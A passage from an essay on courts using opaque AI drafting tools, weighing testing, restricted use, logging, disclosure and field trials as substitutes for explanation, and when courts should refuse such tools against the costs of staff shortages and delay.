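When nobody can explain a tool's outputs, the most useful substitute for an explanation is controlled testing on altered files and files with known answers. If the tool makes no mistakes on 300 files of one kind, its error rate on such files is probably below 1%, because a tool with a higher rate would get all 300 right less than one time in 20.

This is weak evidence about rare cases. If one file in 100 comes from a claimant who was in hospital, a random sample of 300 will include only about three of them, and a tool that misread half of all hospital claims would still get all three right one time in eight. Testers therefore need to add unusual cases, but they can add only those they think of. Understanding the model could help them find others. Testers also have to repeat the tests, because the law and the supplier's model change.

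Narrower use limits the damage from faults that testing misses. A court could allow AI drafts only for small claims about time limits, where mistakes are less serious and easier to check for. The court would lose some of the tool's benefits, and the restriction wouldn't prevent mistakes in the permitted claims. The limit is also hard to maintain if a busy judge can use the same software for everything else.

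A judge can also record a first view before opening the draft. In experiments with lay people, judging first did not reliably protect the final decision, so this is a weak safeguard by itself. It is mainly useful for measuring how the draft affects decisions. Suppose judges record a first view in 200 claims and disagree with the draft in 20. They then switch to the draft's answer in 12 of those, and a reviewer finds that five of the switches were mistakes. The court then knows that the tool corrected seven errors and caused five. It still doesn't know why the tool was wrong in those five, and the method fails if the judge formed the first view from an AI summary instead of the file.

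Logs can't prevent the first error, but they can limit how many follow. UNESCO's draft recommends keeping a trace of a system's processes and results, which a court can use to find other claimants with the same problem. However, a log of the model's inputs and outputs doesn't contain the cause of an output, and it helps only once somebody has a reason to look at it.

Disclosure may give somebody that reason, especially if the party can respond before the judge decides. But even a full copy of an AI summary is of little use to someone who can't afford a lawyer or an appeal.

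Among these substitutes, only a field trial measures the tool's effect on real decisions under real workloads. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in errors from 12% to 10.5%, a court would need about 7,000 cases in each group, whereas each group in the published Dane County analysis had fewer than 950. The court would also need to know which decisions were wrong. A trial that found an average benefit could still miss a fault affecting one claimant in 1,000, and it would not provide a losing claimant with reasons for her result.

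Because these substitutes fail in different ways, a court can combine them. For example, tests before adoption would show which cases to exclude, and logs would reveal some errors the tests missed. But no combination gives a party the reasons for a decision, so the judge must supply them and be able to defend them without relying on the model's output.

### When to refuse, and what refusal costs

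A court should refuse an opaque tool if it can get one that people understand and that works about as well. It should therefore refuse secret bail scores. Refusal is also justified when errors would be serious, nobody can measure how often they happen, and the people affected have no realistic way to correct them. Long-term detention based on an AI assessment of someone's honesty would meet all three conditions. A court may also be justified in refusing a tool that people understand if tests show that judges make more harmful mistakes with it than without it.

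Keeping AI out of the courts also carries risks. The R Street Institute, an American think tank that favours light regulation of AI, reports that 68% of state courts had staff shortages in the past year. It argues that such shortages threaten the right to a speedy trial and keep people in jail longer before trial. An AI tool that shortened the wait could prevent harm even if it did not improve accuracy.

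Suppose the tool with the merely persuasive explanation raises the error rate from 12% to 12.5% but lets the court decide each claim two months sooner. Every 1,000 claims would then involve five more wrong decisions and 2,000 fewer months of waiting. In total, the benefit outweighs the harm unless a wrong decision is worse than 400 months of delay. Many people would accept that exchange for disputes over small bills. But if the five people lose their homes, saving everyone else two months may not justify it, even if the total benefit is greater than the total harm.

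A court should check that AI really saves time before it accepts more errors. Digital Watch's *UNESCO launches AI guidelines for courts and tribunals* reports that AI tools in Argentina increased case processing by nearly 300%, but that figure doesn't measure whether the cases were decided correctly. Something simpler than AI may also save the time. CEPEJ finds that developers of judicial AI often pursue technology for its own sake instead of solving a defined problem. Draft guidelines from the Council of Europe would have courts consider conventional technology first, then introduce AI in phases, with pilots, measurements and the ability to reverse course.

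Refusing to provide a tool doesn't always keep AI out of a court. More than half of the Pakistani judges without JudgeGPT said they frequently used other generative AI. If a court turns down a tool it could test and log, its staff may be using a public chatbot instead, with no record of what they asked or what it answered.
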